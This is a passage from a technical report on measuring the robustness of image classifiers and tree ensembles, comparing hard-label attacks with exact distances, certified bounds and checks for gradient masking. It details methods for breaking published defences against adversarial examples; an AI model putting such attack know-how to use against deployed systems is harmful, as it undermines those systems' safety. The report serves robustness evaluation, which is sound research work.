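The gains are much smaller on adversarially trained models. With 1,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 20.5% of CIFAR-10 images, ADBA on 20.0% and DPAttack on 21.0%. On ImageNet the figures were 44.5%, 45.0% and 48.5%. Liu and colleagues also report 22.5% and 50.5% for a version of DPAttack with a fixed block size, but they chose that size because it had the highest average success rate across the budgets they tested. Each figure comes from 200 images, so half a percentage point is one image, and none of these differences is clearly larger than chance would produce. HopSkipJump succeeded on only 4.5% and 10.5% in the same test.

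These results do not show how close DPAttack comes to a strong gradient-based attack, because the comparison includes no such attack and the results table does not state the perturbation limit. A budget of 1,000 queries is also small for a defended model. In Chen and Gu's tests, RayS's results on adversarially trained models kept improving until about 10,000 queries.

ARS-OPT, Xu and colleagues' version of Sign-OPT with momentum, reduced the mean L2 distance on Swin Transformer from Sign-OPT's 9.90 to 7.21 after 10,000 queries. On Inception-v4 it did slightly worse than Sign-OPT, with 9.30 against 8.79. Restricting the random directions to coarse patterns of 56 × 56 pixels gave much lower distances, 3.92 on Inception-v4 and 3.99 on Swin.

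Another variant, PARS-OPT, takes some directions from the gradients of substitute networks that the attacker owns. With two substitutes, it reached a mean distance of 3.05 on Inception and 3.23 on Swin. On CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, it reached 8.38, while Sign-OPT reached 35.71 with the same 10,000 queries. Sign-OPT therefore overestimated CLIP's mean distance at least fourfold. PARS-OPT still receives only labels from the model under attack, but its results depend on how closely the substitutes resemble that model.

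Xu and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained ImageNet models and MIMIR, which they describe as the best defence on RobustBench. Their methods gave the best results of the attacks they compared, again in L2. All of those were hard-label attacks, some of which used substitute networks, so this test doesn't measure the gap between hard-label and gradient-based attacks either.

Hard-label attacks now need fewer queries, at least on undefended models, but neither paper shows that the gap in measured accuracy has closed. With 40,000 queries, RayS left accuracy 3.4 points higher than projected gradient descent did on the standard adversarially trained model and 1.0 point higher on TRADES. With 10,000 queries on Kulkarni and Weng's base model, it left accuracy more than 7 points higher than AutoAttack did.

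DPAttack may not narrow that difference, because it searches the same kind of sign directions as RayS. Liu and colleagues prove only that it should find good directions sooner. Its better start could still lead it to a different local minimum, nearer or farther away. Running DPAttack for 40,000 queries on a RobustBench model, whose accuracy under AutoAttack is already public, would measure the gap directly.

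## How close do the estimates come to the true distance where it is known?

Even a direct comparison between DPAttack and AutoAttack would only compare two upper bounds on the true distance. If two attacks find distances of 1.4 and 1.3, the first is at least 0.1 too high, but the true distance could be 1.2 or 0.2. To measure the error, we need an exact solution, which gives the true distance, or at least a proved lower bound, which limits how large the error can be.

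Two attacks can agree and still both overestimate the true distance, because they can miss the same closer adversarial examples. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, ran Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump on a robustly trained classifier of MNIST digits. The attacks found average L2 distances of 3.08 and 3.04, about 1% apart. Because the classifier is made of decision trees, a solver can compute the true distance. It averaged 0.67, so both estimates were about 4.5 times the true average.

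Several gradient-based attacks can also overestimate the robustness of the same model. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) found that three established attacks, including projected gradient descent, overestimated the L2 robustness of networks trained to resist L∞ perturbations, sometimes by a large margin. They discovered this only by building a stronger attack, whose distances are also upper bounds on the true distance.

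### How to compute a true distance

Exact methods divide the input space into pieces on which the classifier behaves simply, then find the closest wrong-label point in each piece. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. Each training example has a cell of inputs that are closer to it than to any other training example. Finding the point in a cell closest to a given input is a convex problem, so any local minimum is the global minimum.

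A decision tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether a pixel is brighter than 0.4, so each of its end points, or leaves, covers a box-shaped region of inputs. A ReLU network is linear within any region where the same neurons are switched on. An ensemble of hundreds of trees or a network with thousands of neurons has too many combinations of leaves or active neurons to check one by one. Solvers for mixed-integer linear programs represent each choice as a 0-or-1 variable and use bounds to rule out many combinations at once.

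Computing the exact distance is still slow. Marro and Lombardi prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The method in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) could handle networks of only a few hundred neurons. On Zhang and colleagues' slowest image model, the exact solution took 74 minutes per image, while HopSkipJump took about two seconds.

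### Hard-label attacks on tree ensembles

Zhang and colleagues attacked ensembles of boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees to choose a label. They tested ordinary models and robustly trained ones, for which the training algorithm chooses each tree's questions assuming the worst permitted perturbation. The table gives average L∞ distances, with all features scaled from 0 to 1. The numbers in brackets are each estimate divided by the exact distance. Webspam contains web pages, HIGGS contains particle physics measurements, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

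| Data (number of features) | Training | Exact | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (10) | standard | 0.222 | 0.256 (1.2) | 0.258 (1.2) |
| Breast cancer (10) | robust | 0.401 | 0.405 (1.0) | 0.403 (1.0) |
| HIGGS (28) | standard | 0.004 | 0.012 (3.0) | 0.009 (2.3) |
| HIGGS (28) | robust | 0.009 | 0.016 (1.8) | 0.015 (1.7) |
| Webspam (254) | standard | 0.0008 | 0.023 (29) | 0.013 (16) |
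| Webspam (254) | robust | 0.015 | 0.043 (2.9) | 0.047 (3.1) |
| MNIST (784) | standard | 0.014 | 0.117 (8.4) | 0.195 (14) |
| MNIST (784) | robust | 0.270 | 0.389 (1.4) | 0.513 (1.9) |
| Fashion-MNIST (784) | standard | 0.013 | 0.065 (5.0) | 0.155 (12) |
| Fashion-MNIST (784) | robust | 0.076 | 0.154 (2.0) | 0.254 (3.3) |

The ratios are approximate because some of the exact averages cover as few as 50 inputs, while the attack averages cover 500 or more. The attacks had sizable query budgets. HopSkipJump's probes rose from 100 to 632 per round, which implies 40 rounds and about 17,000 probes per input if it followed its usual schedule. Sign-OPT made 200 queries per round.

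The attacks can rank models in the wrong order. The standard webspam model's true distance is a fifth of the standard HIGGS model's, but both attacks make the webspam model look more robust. HopSkipJump's estimate for the webspam model is nearly twice its estimate for the HIGGS model.

The attacks also understate the gain from robust training. On MNIST, this training increased the true distance about 19-fold, but HopSkipJump's estimate rose only 3.3-fold and Sign-OPT's 2.6-fold. Both attacks overestimate the robustness of both models, but by a much larger factor for the undefended one. HopSkipJump's ratio of estimated to true distance falls from 8.4 on the undefended model to 1.4 on the robust one because the true distance grew. The search did not improve, since its estimates exceeded the true distance by an average of 0.103 on the undefended model and 0.119 on the robust one.

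In L2, the errors on images were larger. HopSkipJump's estimate was 34 times the true distance on the standard MNIST model and 12 times on the standard Fashion-MNIST model. On the robustly trained models, the ratios were 4.5 and 5.8.

Zhang and colleagues blame the shape of the boundary, which is made of flat faces that meet at right angles. Suppose the original input is at (0, 0) and the label is wrong in two overlapping regions: where x is at least 3 and y at least 4, and where x is at least 4 and y at least 1. An attack that has reached the corner at (3, 4) is at an L2 distance of 5 from the original, while the nearest adversarial example, at (4, 1), is at a distance of 4.12. To get there along the boundary, the attack must first move to (4, 4), which is 5.66 from the original, so any small step from the corner that keeps the label wrong increases the distance.

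Their white-box attack avoids many of these traps by changing the leaf that an input reaches in one tree at a time, which can move the input directly from one box to another. On the robust MNIST model, its average L∞ distance was 0.290, 7% above the exact one, and it took about a seventh of HopSkipJump's running time. An attacker who could see the trees could therefore easily find much closer adversarial examples.

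### Nearest neighbours and single trees

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, compared OPT with exact L∞ distances on simpler, undefended classifiers, using 100 inputs from each of nine datasets. On nearest-neighbour classifiers, OPT's average distance was 1.4 to 4.8 times the exact one, with a median ratio of 3.0. On single decision trees, the ratios ranged from 1.3 to 2.0. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) had reported that, on three small datasets, distances from a hard-label attack by the team that developed OPT were similar to the exact ones.

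High dimension cannot fully explain the overestimates. One of Yang and colleagues' datasets, two interlocking crescents of points, has only two features, yet OPT's average distance for a nearest-neighbour classifier was 0.129, compared with an exact average of 0.058. A mismatch between the L2 and L∞ norms cannot fully explain the gap either. In two dimensions, finding the smallest L2 perturbation would overestimate the L∞ distance by a factor of at most √2, but OPT's average was 2.2 times the exact one.

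### Small neural networks

For neural networks, the closest comparison is between exact distances and mostly gradient-based attacks. Marro and Lombardi trained small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, some of them adversarially. For each image, they kept the smallest perturbation found by six gradient-based attacks and a seventh that used random noise, and they computed the exact L∞ distance with the MIPVerify solver. The attacks' average distance was 4.1% too high on MNIST and 2.2% too high on CIFAR-10. These averages leave out the 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images for which the solver did not reach an exact answer, and those images may be harder for attacks too.

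The estimated distances also had a nearly perfect linear relation to the true distances. Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack whose estimates were always 10% too high would be almost as useful as an exact one, because an evaluator could correct for the error. The hard-label results on trees can't be corrected by a constant factor, because the ratio of HopSkipJump's estimate to the true distance ranged from 1.0 to 29 across models.

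The pool did not include HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT or RayS, so their errors cannot be inferred from its small error. Marro and Lombardi published the exact and approximate adversarial examples as a dataset, UG100, for testing other attacks. Anyone could use it to measure a hard-label attack's error on the same networks and images.

### Bracketing the true distance

When an exact solution is out of reach, a certified lower bound and a hard-label distance can still bracket the truth. Suppose someone has proved that no L2 perturbation smaller than 0.5 changes the label of an image, and a hard-label attack finds a valid adversarial example at 1.4. Then

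0.5 ≤ d(x) ≤ 1.4.

If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 1.4 and the proven lower bound is 0.5, the attack's estimate could be anywhere from exactly right to 2.8 times too high. The model is robust on this image at a limit of 0.4 and not robust at 1.5, but whether it is robust at 1.0 is unknown. If a second model has a bracket of 0.7 to 1.1 for the same image, we can't tell which model is more robust on it. Rerunning the attack without improving on 1.4 doesn't narrow the bracket. Narrowing it requires a closer adversarial example or a higher proven lower bound.

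Proofs and attacks together also bound robust accuracy. If 30 of 100 images are proven robust at the chosen perturbation limit, and an attack succeeds on 45 others, robust accuracy lies between 30% and 55%. The attack alone would give an estimate of 55%. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) determined the exact robust accuracy of two small MNIST networks by finding either a proof or an adversarial example for every test image.

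*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) gives a simple way to prove a lower bound on the true distance for tree ensembles. A change within a given L∞ limit can move an input to only some of each tree's leaves. The method takes the most harmful reachable output from each tree and adds them up. If this total leaves the label unchanged, no change within the limit can alter it. The bound can be lower than the true distance because the most harmful leaves may be incompatible. For example, one leaf may require a pixel to be above 0.6 while another requires the same pixel to be below 0.4. Considering trees in small groups rules out many of these impossible combinations and raises the bound.

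The next table shows average L∞ distances for robustly trained ensembles. The weak bound comes from a cruder method that lets the solver's 0-or-1 variables take values in between.

| Data | Weak lower bound | Better lower bound | Exact | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.078 | 0.399 | 0.400 | 0.404 |
| MNIST | 0.019 | 0.253 | 0.264 | 0.367 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.009 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.153 |
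| Webspam | 0.0024 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.048 |

The middle of a bracket is a poor estimate of the true distance. The exact MNIST distance lies close to the bottom of the bracket with the better bound, but in the upper half with the weak one. Its position depends on which of the two methods did worse, and an evaluator cannot tell which did without knowing the exact distance.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) used white-box attacks to find L2 distances for classifiers that take a vote among the K nearest training images. The task was to tell zeros from eights. As K rose from 1 to 9, the smallest distance that any attack found rose from 2.49 to 3.79, while the proved lower bound fell from 2.27 to 2.18. The true distance lies between these two values, so raising K may have made the classifier much more robust or slightly less so.

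The bracket between a certified bound and an attack's estimate is also of little use if the attack fails. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) reports that the Boundary Attack was not effective against its MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, which have certified bounds but add random noise to their inputs. The noise disrupts the attack's search, so the distances it found are probably well above the true ones.

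### An estimated lower bound is not a proof

CLEVER was meant to give a lower bound on how far an input must move before a neural network changes its label. Let m be the correct class's score minus the highest other score. If moving a distance s can change m by at most Ls, the label cannot change within a distance of m/L. A proof has to show that L is large enough for every point nearby. CLEVER instead measures gradients at randomly chosen points and estimates L from the largest ones. If it misses the steepest places, its estimate of L is too small, which makes the lower bound too high.

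Suppose m = 2 and the true L is 4, which gives a valid lower bound of m/L = 0.5. If L is estimated at 1.67 from sampled gradients, CLEVER's score is 1.2. The true distance could still be 0.6, even though the score and a hard-label distance of 1.4 appear to bracket it tightly. A larger error would be easier to spot. If L were estimated at 1, the score would be 2.0, which can't be a valid lower bound because there is an adversarial example at 1.4.

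In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Ian Goodfellow showed how far wrong the score can go. He placed a staircase function in front of an ordinary, undefended network:

h(x) = ⌈255x⌉ / 255.

A staircase function rounds each pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255. The function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero at all the random samples, and CLEVER rates the model as extremely robust. But an image stored with the usual 256 brightness levels passes through unchanged, so the network gives every such image the same label as it would without the function.

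CLEVER's theory does not allow jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a steep ramp, narrow enough for random samples to miss. The function then meets the theory's conditions, but the score is still wrong. Ordinary computer rounding errors can have a similar effect, and CLEVER does not flag them. Goodfellow notes that CLEVER only estimates a bound and does not guarantee one.

A proof holds only for the arithmetic it assumes. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested verifiers on networks with a planted fault that depends on tiny numerical differences between computing environments. MIPVerify, the solver that Marro and Lombardi used, wrongly certified 97% robust accuracy for some of them. Because these networks were built to fool verifiers, they give little reason to doubt exact results on ordinary networks, but a careful evaluator would still check that no attack finds an adversarial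 example inside a certified distance.

### From trees and small networks to large image models

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that exact verification is generally possible for decision trees but not for state-of-the-art neural networks, the models that matter most in this report.

The ratios from trees may be too pessimistic for adversarially trained networks, which usually have smoother boundaries. A tree ensemble's boundary has only steps and corners. A defence that rounds pixel values also creates sharp corners, so the results on trees may be a better guide to it than results on ordinary networks.

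But HopSkipJump's L∞ estimates were less accurate on standard ensembles with more features. They were at most three times too high on ensembles with 54 features or fewer, and at least four times too high on those with 254 or more. Even the ensemble with the most features has only 784, about a quarter as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

On Chen and Gu's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the true average distance is at most what RayS found. HopSkipJump's estimate was therefore at least 58% too high and Sign-OPT's at least five times too high, which is within the range seen on trees. RayS's error is harder to estimate because none of the comparisons with known true distances included it.

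## Which checks can reveal that a hard-label estimate is too high?

Nobody can compute the true distance for a large image model, so an evaluator has to look for signs that the attack's search failed. Some checks use only the attack's own results, and others compare its results with those of a different attack. The most informative checks run the attack on a task that any sound attack can solve.

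### Checks on the attack's own results

The simplest check is to double the query budget and see whether the distances shrink. Carlini and colleagues recommend this for every iterative attack. They note that gradient-based attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while attacks without gradients may need more than 100,000 queries.

If doubling the query budget lowers the distance, the first estimate was too high, but if the distance stays the same, the estimate may still be too high. The Boundary Attack's median distance on an undefended ImageNet network fell by only 13% between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, then by more than 90% between 5,000 and 20,000. Doubling more than once is therefore worthwhile, as is checking the distances along with the success rate, which changes only when a distance crosses the limit.

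Doubling also fails to detect a search that has settled in the wrong place, such as a binary search that skips a thin wrong-label region. Random labels can also make a search look converged when it isn't. On Byun and colleagues' noisy network, HopSkipJump seemed to have converged until repeated queries and voting found many more adversarial examples.

Restarting the attack from other points catches some of these failures. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten starting points. For a hard-label attack, these should lie in different directions from the original image, such as random noise and pictures from several other classes. The evaluator keeps the smallest distance found for each image. If ten runs on one image end at distances between 1.1 and 2.3, the result depends heavily on the starting point, and an eleventh run might well find a smaller distance. Close agreement between runs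 is weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because all ten can miss the same small region. Ten restarts with a doubled budget use twenty times as many queries as a single run with the original budget, but a random sample of a hundred images is enough to expose a large error.

The next check is to plot robust accuracy against perturbation size and look for impossible results. An attack that minimises distance needs only one run, because sorting the distances gives the accuracy at every perturbation limit. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 can turn any image into the same flat grey, so no model can do better than guessing at an L∞ limit of 0.5. One query gives the model's label for the grey image, and every image from another class then has a true distance of at most 0.5. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than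 9, so a median estimate above 9 must be too high.

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found an impossible curve in the paper that introduced SABRE, a defence that processes each image before classifying it. The curve showed about 93% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.5. The evaluation code had replaced a usable gradient with a much worse approximation. When Carlini changed one line to restore the gradient, projected gradient descent reduced robust accuracy to 0%. SABRE's designers had not run a hard-label attack, but the faulty line affected only the gradients, so such an attack would have received the same labels with or without it.

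People can also misread the curve. One defence combines several networks, and its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.5. They took the falling curve as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same 40% as a clear sign of masking, and their attack cut the defence's accuracy at a limit of 0.031 from 57% to less than 5%.

A normal-looking curve is weak evidence that the estimate is right. If an attack reports distances of 0.06 where the true distances are 0.03, the curve has an ordinary shape but is in the wrong place. A curve made from sorted distances also can't rise, so it never shows the increase in accuracy that reveals some faulty gradient-based attacks.

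Evaluators should also confirm that the attack always succeeds when the perturbation has no limit, since any attack can then turn the image into a picture of something else. Tramèr and colleagues suspected an error in the evaluation of a speech-recognition defence because its designers' attack often failed even with no limit on the perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues' own version always succeeded, and the defence barely increased the distortion the attack needed.

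Hard-label attacks pass this check almost automatically because they start from an image the model already gets wrong. A failure usually means the attack found no starting image. The evaluator should report these cases separately and not count them as robust.

### Comparing attacks image by image

An attack that does worse on average can still find the closest adversarial example for some images. Suppose that, for the same five images, a hard-label attack finds L∞ distances of 4, 9, 12, 7 and 20, in units of 1/255, and a gradient-based attack finds 10, 6, 11, 9 and 9. At a limit of 8, robust accuracy is 60% under the hard-label attack and 80% under the gradient-based one. Taking the smaller distance for each image gives 4, 6, 11, 7 and 9, which lowers robust accuracy to 40%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this combined figure. It can still be too high, but it is never higher than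 the figure from either attack alone.

The comparison can also reveal gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues expect gradient-free attacks to "almost always do worse" than gradient-based ones, which have more information, both on average and on nearly every image. If a hard-label attack succeeds on images where gradient-based attacks fail, they advise examining those images to find out why. RobustBench automates part of this check. It flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if the score-based Square Attack yields lower accuracy than the gradient-based attacks do, according to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021).

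A hard-label attack that outperforms a gradient-based attack suggests gradient masking but does not always prove it, since the gradient-based attack may have had bad settings. If the hard-label attack does worse, the gradients may be sound or its own search may be poor. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's malware results fit either explanation.

In the table, an attack succeeds if it finds adversarial examples for many images within the limit that the defence claims to withstand.

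| Gradient-based attack | Hard-label attack | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The defence fails | Keep the smaller distance for each image |
| Fails | Succeeds | The defence fails, and its gradients are masked or the gradient-based attack has a fault | Repair the gradient-based attack, which may find still closer examples |
| Succeeds | Fails | The defence fails, and something hindered the hard-label search | Discard the hard-label estimate and look for randomness or image processing |
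| Fails | Fails | The model is robust, or both attacks have failed | Test whether either attack could have succeeded |

The failure of two attacks proves little about robustness if one feature of the defence, such as rounding or random noise, can stop both. Suppose, for illustration, that one new defence in five is truly robust, and that each attack fails on every robust defence and on half of the others. If one attack fails, the chance that the defence is robust rises from 20% to 33%. If the second attack fails for unrelated reasons, the chance rises to 50%. But if the same random noise always stops both attacks, the chance stays at 33% after the second failure.

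ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its designers reported that it resisted several gradient-based attacks, a score-based attack and the Boundary Attack. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the designers' main gradient-based attack, which left 35% accuracy on a CIFAR-10 model with standard training and 50% on an adversarially trained one. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random choices of deleted pixels at each step, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training without ME-Net keeps more than 40% on the same type of network, so ME-Net had made the adversarially trained model less robust.

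### Following the boundary with gradients

Gradient-based attacks usually start near the original image, where gradient masking is often worst. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack that uses gradients but follows the route of the hard-label Boundary Attack. This attack, often called the Brendel & Bethge attack, starts from a distant image that the model gets wrong, uses a binary search to reach the decision boundary, and then follows the boundary towards the original image.

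Let x be the original image and x̃ the current one. Let m be the log-probability of the correct class minus the highest log-probability of any other class, so that m is zero on the boundary. At each step the attack computes the gradient ∇m and chooses the step δ that makes

‖x − x̃ − δ‖

as small as possible, subject to three conditions:

- m(x̃) + ∇m · δ = 0, which keeps the new image approximately on the boundary
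- the L2 length of δ stays within a set radius, because the approximation holds only nearby
- x̃ + δ is a valid image

HopSkipJump needs hundreds of labels to roughly estimate the boundary's direction. The Brendel & Bethge attack gets that direction from a single gradient calculation, and its L2 version usually nearly converges after 10 to 20 queries.

The attack did best on a model with known masking. On the MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ perturbations, the attack's median L2 distance was 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Schott and colleagues had measured 1.4 on this network with the hard-label Boundary Attack, so their estimate was probably about 20% too high, although the two tests used different samples of images. On Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the new attack did almost no better than projected gradient descent, leaving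 57.0% accuracy rather than 57.1% at an L∞ limit of 0.03.

An evaluator can start this attack from the final image of a hard-label attack. If it finds an adversarial example closer to the original image, the hard-label attack overestimated the minimum distance by at least the difference. Restarts are still worthwhile, because the attack did 15% to 19% worse when Brendel and colleagues ran it once instead of five times.

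Tramèr and colleagues used the Brendel & Bethge attack to finish evaluating an ensemble whose designers had reported 48% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.01. They first tripled the step size of projected gradient descent, which cut accuracy to 26%. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 250 cut it to 10%, and repeating each attack three times cut it to 7%. The Brendel & Bethge attack then lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times on the remaining images lowered accuracy to 0%.

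The method requires a useful gradient at the boundary, so rounding can make it fail. It can also end at the same local minimum as the hard-label attack, especially if it starts from that attack's result.

### Could the attack have succeeded?

If an attack finds no adversarial examples on the defended model, the evaluator can run it on models where it should succeed. The obvious choice is the same model without the defence. Carlini and colleagues also recommend keeping any parts the designers did not add for security. If the attack still fails, the remaining parts are probably blocking it.

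This would have raised an alarm about Zimmer and colleagues' selective defences, because PopSkipJump did suspiciously badly on their undefended networks too.

An attack's success on an undefended model shows only that the code works. HopSkipJump's success on undefended models did not reveal how far it would fall behind RayS on an adversarially trained one. A harder test puts one component of the defence, such as a rounding step, in front of an undefended network. Rounding alone should add little robustness, so a large rise in the measured distance suggests that the rounding is hindering the attack's search for closer adversarial examples.

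An evaluator can make a randomised defence deterministic by drawing its random values once and reusing them for every query. If the attack still fails, random labels are not the only obstacle. If it succeeds, Carlini and colleagues suggest gradually restoring the randomness and watching the success rate fall. But the distance measured with fixed noise is not the defended model's true distance, because an image that fools the model under one noise pattern may not fool it under another.

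Tramèr and colleagues used this method on the MNIST version of the generative classifier that sometimes mislabels unperturbed images. Each of their adversarial examples fooled it about 90% of the time. When they fixed the random codes, the attack succeeded every time, so the earlier failures came from the classifier's randomness rather than a weak search.

An evaluator can also test the attack on a defence that other researchers have already broken, preferably one that works in a similar way. For a new defence that deletes random pixels, this could be ME-Net. If ME-Net still looks as robust as its designers claimed, the attack is too weak for the new defence as well. SABRE's designers knew that other researchers had broken ME-Net, which is similar to SABRE, but they compared the two defences without trying a similar attack on SABRE.

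Random search is a very weak baseline for a hard-label attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on about a hundred images, starting with large ones and shrinking the range after each success. If this finds a closer adversarial example than the hard-label attack did, the attack has a serious fault. Failing to find one is little evidence that the attack worked well, because random search can easily miss adversarial examples in thousands of dimensions.

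### Planting an adversarial example

A broken defence may differ from the new one in ways that matter to the attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, avoid most of this problem by changing only the last layer of the defended network, so that every test image has an adversarial example within the limit. For a CIFAR-10 image and an L∞ limit ε of 8/255, the test usually goes as follows:

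1. Draw 999 random images from the region within ε of the original. Draw one more at a corner of that region, where every value has changed by the full ε.
2. Run the original and all the new images through the defended network up to its last layer, and record the outputs.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes. It must put the original and the 999 inner images in one class and the corner image in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
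4. Move the new decision boundary almost all the way to the corner image, so that few other images count as adversarial. Rescale the new layer so that its outputs cover the same range as the old ones.
5. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on this two-class model. The corner image is an adversarial example at a distance of ε, so a strong enough attack should find one within the limit.
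6. Try random images from the same region. If they succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test was too easy to be informative.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images, and required an attack to succeed on 95% of the images. The designers' own attacks failed the test for 11 of the 13 defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

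One of these two defences had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but its designers' attack found an adversarial example in only 4% of the planted tests. A setting in the evaluation code let the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the attack's steps from 20 to 75. The attack then passed every planted test, and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

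The other defence includes a detector that rejects suspicious images. For such defences, Zimmermann and colleagues plant an example that the detector accepts, then repeat the test with the detector's decisions reversed. An attack that ignores the detector should not pass both versions. The designers' attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. An attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

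An easy version of the test can fail to separate weak attacks from strong ones, as it would have on another defence. There, projected gradient descent left the model with 32.32% accuracy, Auto-PGD left 8.16% and FAB left 0.71%. As Zimmermann and colleagues moved the boundary closer to the planted image, the two weaker attacks' success rates on the test fell, while FAB's stayed at 100%.

Two faulty evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the attack tried to change the model's predicted label instead of moving away from the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The planted test couldn't expose this because its two-class model makes no mistakes on the original images. The other evaluated Feature Scattering, one of the defences whose false robustness RayS exposed. Random images succeeded more than 75% of the time in its planted test, so the test was too easy. Having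 only two classes may also have helped the attack, since Croce and Hein's gradient-based attacks improved greatly on this defence when they targeted each wrong class in turn.

An attack can also fail the test and still break a defence, as four of the improved attacks did. The adversarial examples they found are valid, but a better attack might find more.

Zimmermann and colleagues say the test works for any type of attack, including hard-label ones, though they describe no hard-label results. For a hard-label attack, the planted distance also gives a minimum for the error. If the attack reports 20/255 when there is a planted example at 8/255, its estimate is at least 2.5 times too high. Starting the search from the planted image would invalidate the test, because the attack would already have the example it is supposed to find.

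The position of the planted image can favour a particular attack. RayS searches only directions in which every value changes by the same amount, and the corner image lies in one of those directions. An evaluator could also plant images in which only a few values have changed, to find out whether RayS misses other kinds of adversarial example.

### Which indicators of attack failure carry over?

Pintor and colleagues developed six indicators that automatically detect problems in gradient-based attacks. The last column of the table is an inference from how hard-label attacks work, not a result from their paper.

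| Indicator | Sign of trouble in a gradient-based attack | Use with a hard-label attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | None |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more between very similar images | Repeat queries near the boundary and count label changes |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns another image | Save the closest wrong-label image found at any point |
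| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss is still improving in the final steps | Track the smallest distance found so far |
| Transfer failure | The final image fools a substitute model but not the defended one | Check which model the attack actually queried |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Shows only that the attack found no starting image |

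Pintor and colleagues found that projected gradient descent in four widely used software libraries returned the last image it reached, even if that image was not adversarial and an earlier one was. This common fault is called silent success. Another fault, transfer failure, occurs when images that fool one model do not fool the defended one. It may apply to Tiwari and colleagues' test of REGroup, in which the hard-label attack appears to have searched for the undefended network's boundary.

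The indicator for incomplete optimisation needs to be changed for hard-label attacks. Pintor and colleagues divide the improvement in the last ten steps by the total improvement and flag the attack if the result reaches 1%. Hard-label attacks start very far from the original image, which makes the total improvement large. If the distance falls from 40 to 1.3 and then, in the final steps, to 1.0, the last improvement is only 0.8% of the total, so the attack isn't flagged even though the estimate has just dropped by 23%. Dividing by the current distance would avoid this. The improvement also needs to be measured over thousands of queries, because a hard-label attack often makes many in a row without finding a closer image.

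On k-WTA, the defence designed to make gradients useless, the original attack triggered four of the six indicators. Pintor and colleagues then averaged the gradients, kept the best image and ran more steps, which cut robust accuracy from 67% to 9% on 100 images. The improved attack still triggered two indicators, and a more computationally intensive attack by Tramèr and colleagues did reduce accuracy to almost zero. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator is triggered.

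### Passing the masking checklist is not enough

Athalye and colleagues described five signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, attacks with no limit on perturbation size sometimes fail, random sampling finds adversarial examples, and raising the perturbation limit does not help the attacker. They said these signs might not cover every case, but many later papers treated the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not rely on masking.

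*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or inner layers and learns the noise's strength during training. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained image classifiers with and without the noise and attacked them with ten steps of projected gradient descent, restarted five times. They then repeated the attack on the noisy networks, averaging the gradient over 25 random draws of the noise at each step.

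The table shows robust accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes for the version with noise in the weights and one learned noise level per layer.

| L∞ limit | Without noise | With noise, ordinary attack | With noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

The noise seemed to add 5 to 10 points of robustness, but when the attack used averaged gradients, the noisy network did worse than the one without noise. Popovic and colleagues found the same reversal in every other version they tested with projected gradient descent, including one that used a different type of network and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Even the estimates in the last column may be too high, because the attack ran for only ten steps.

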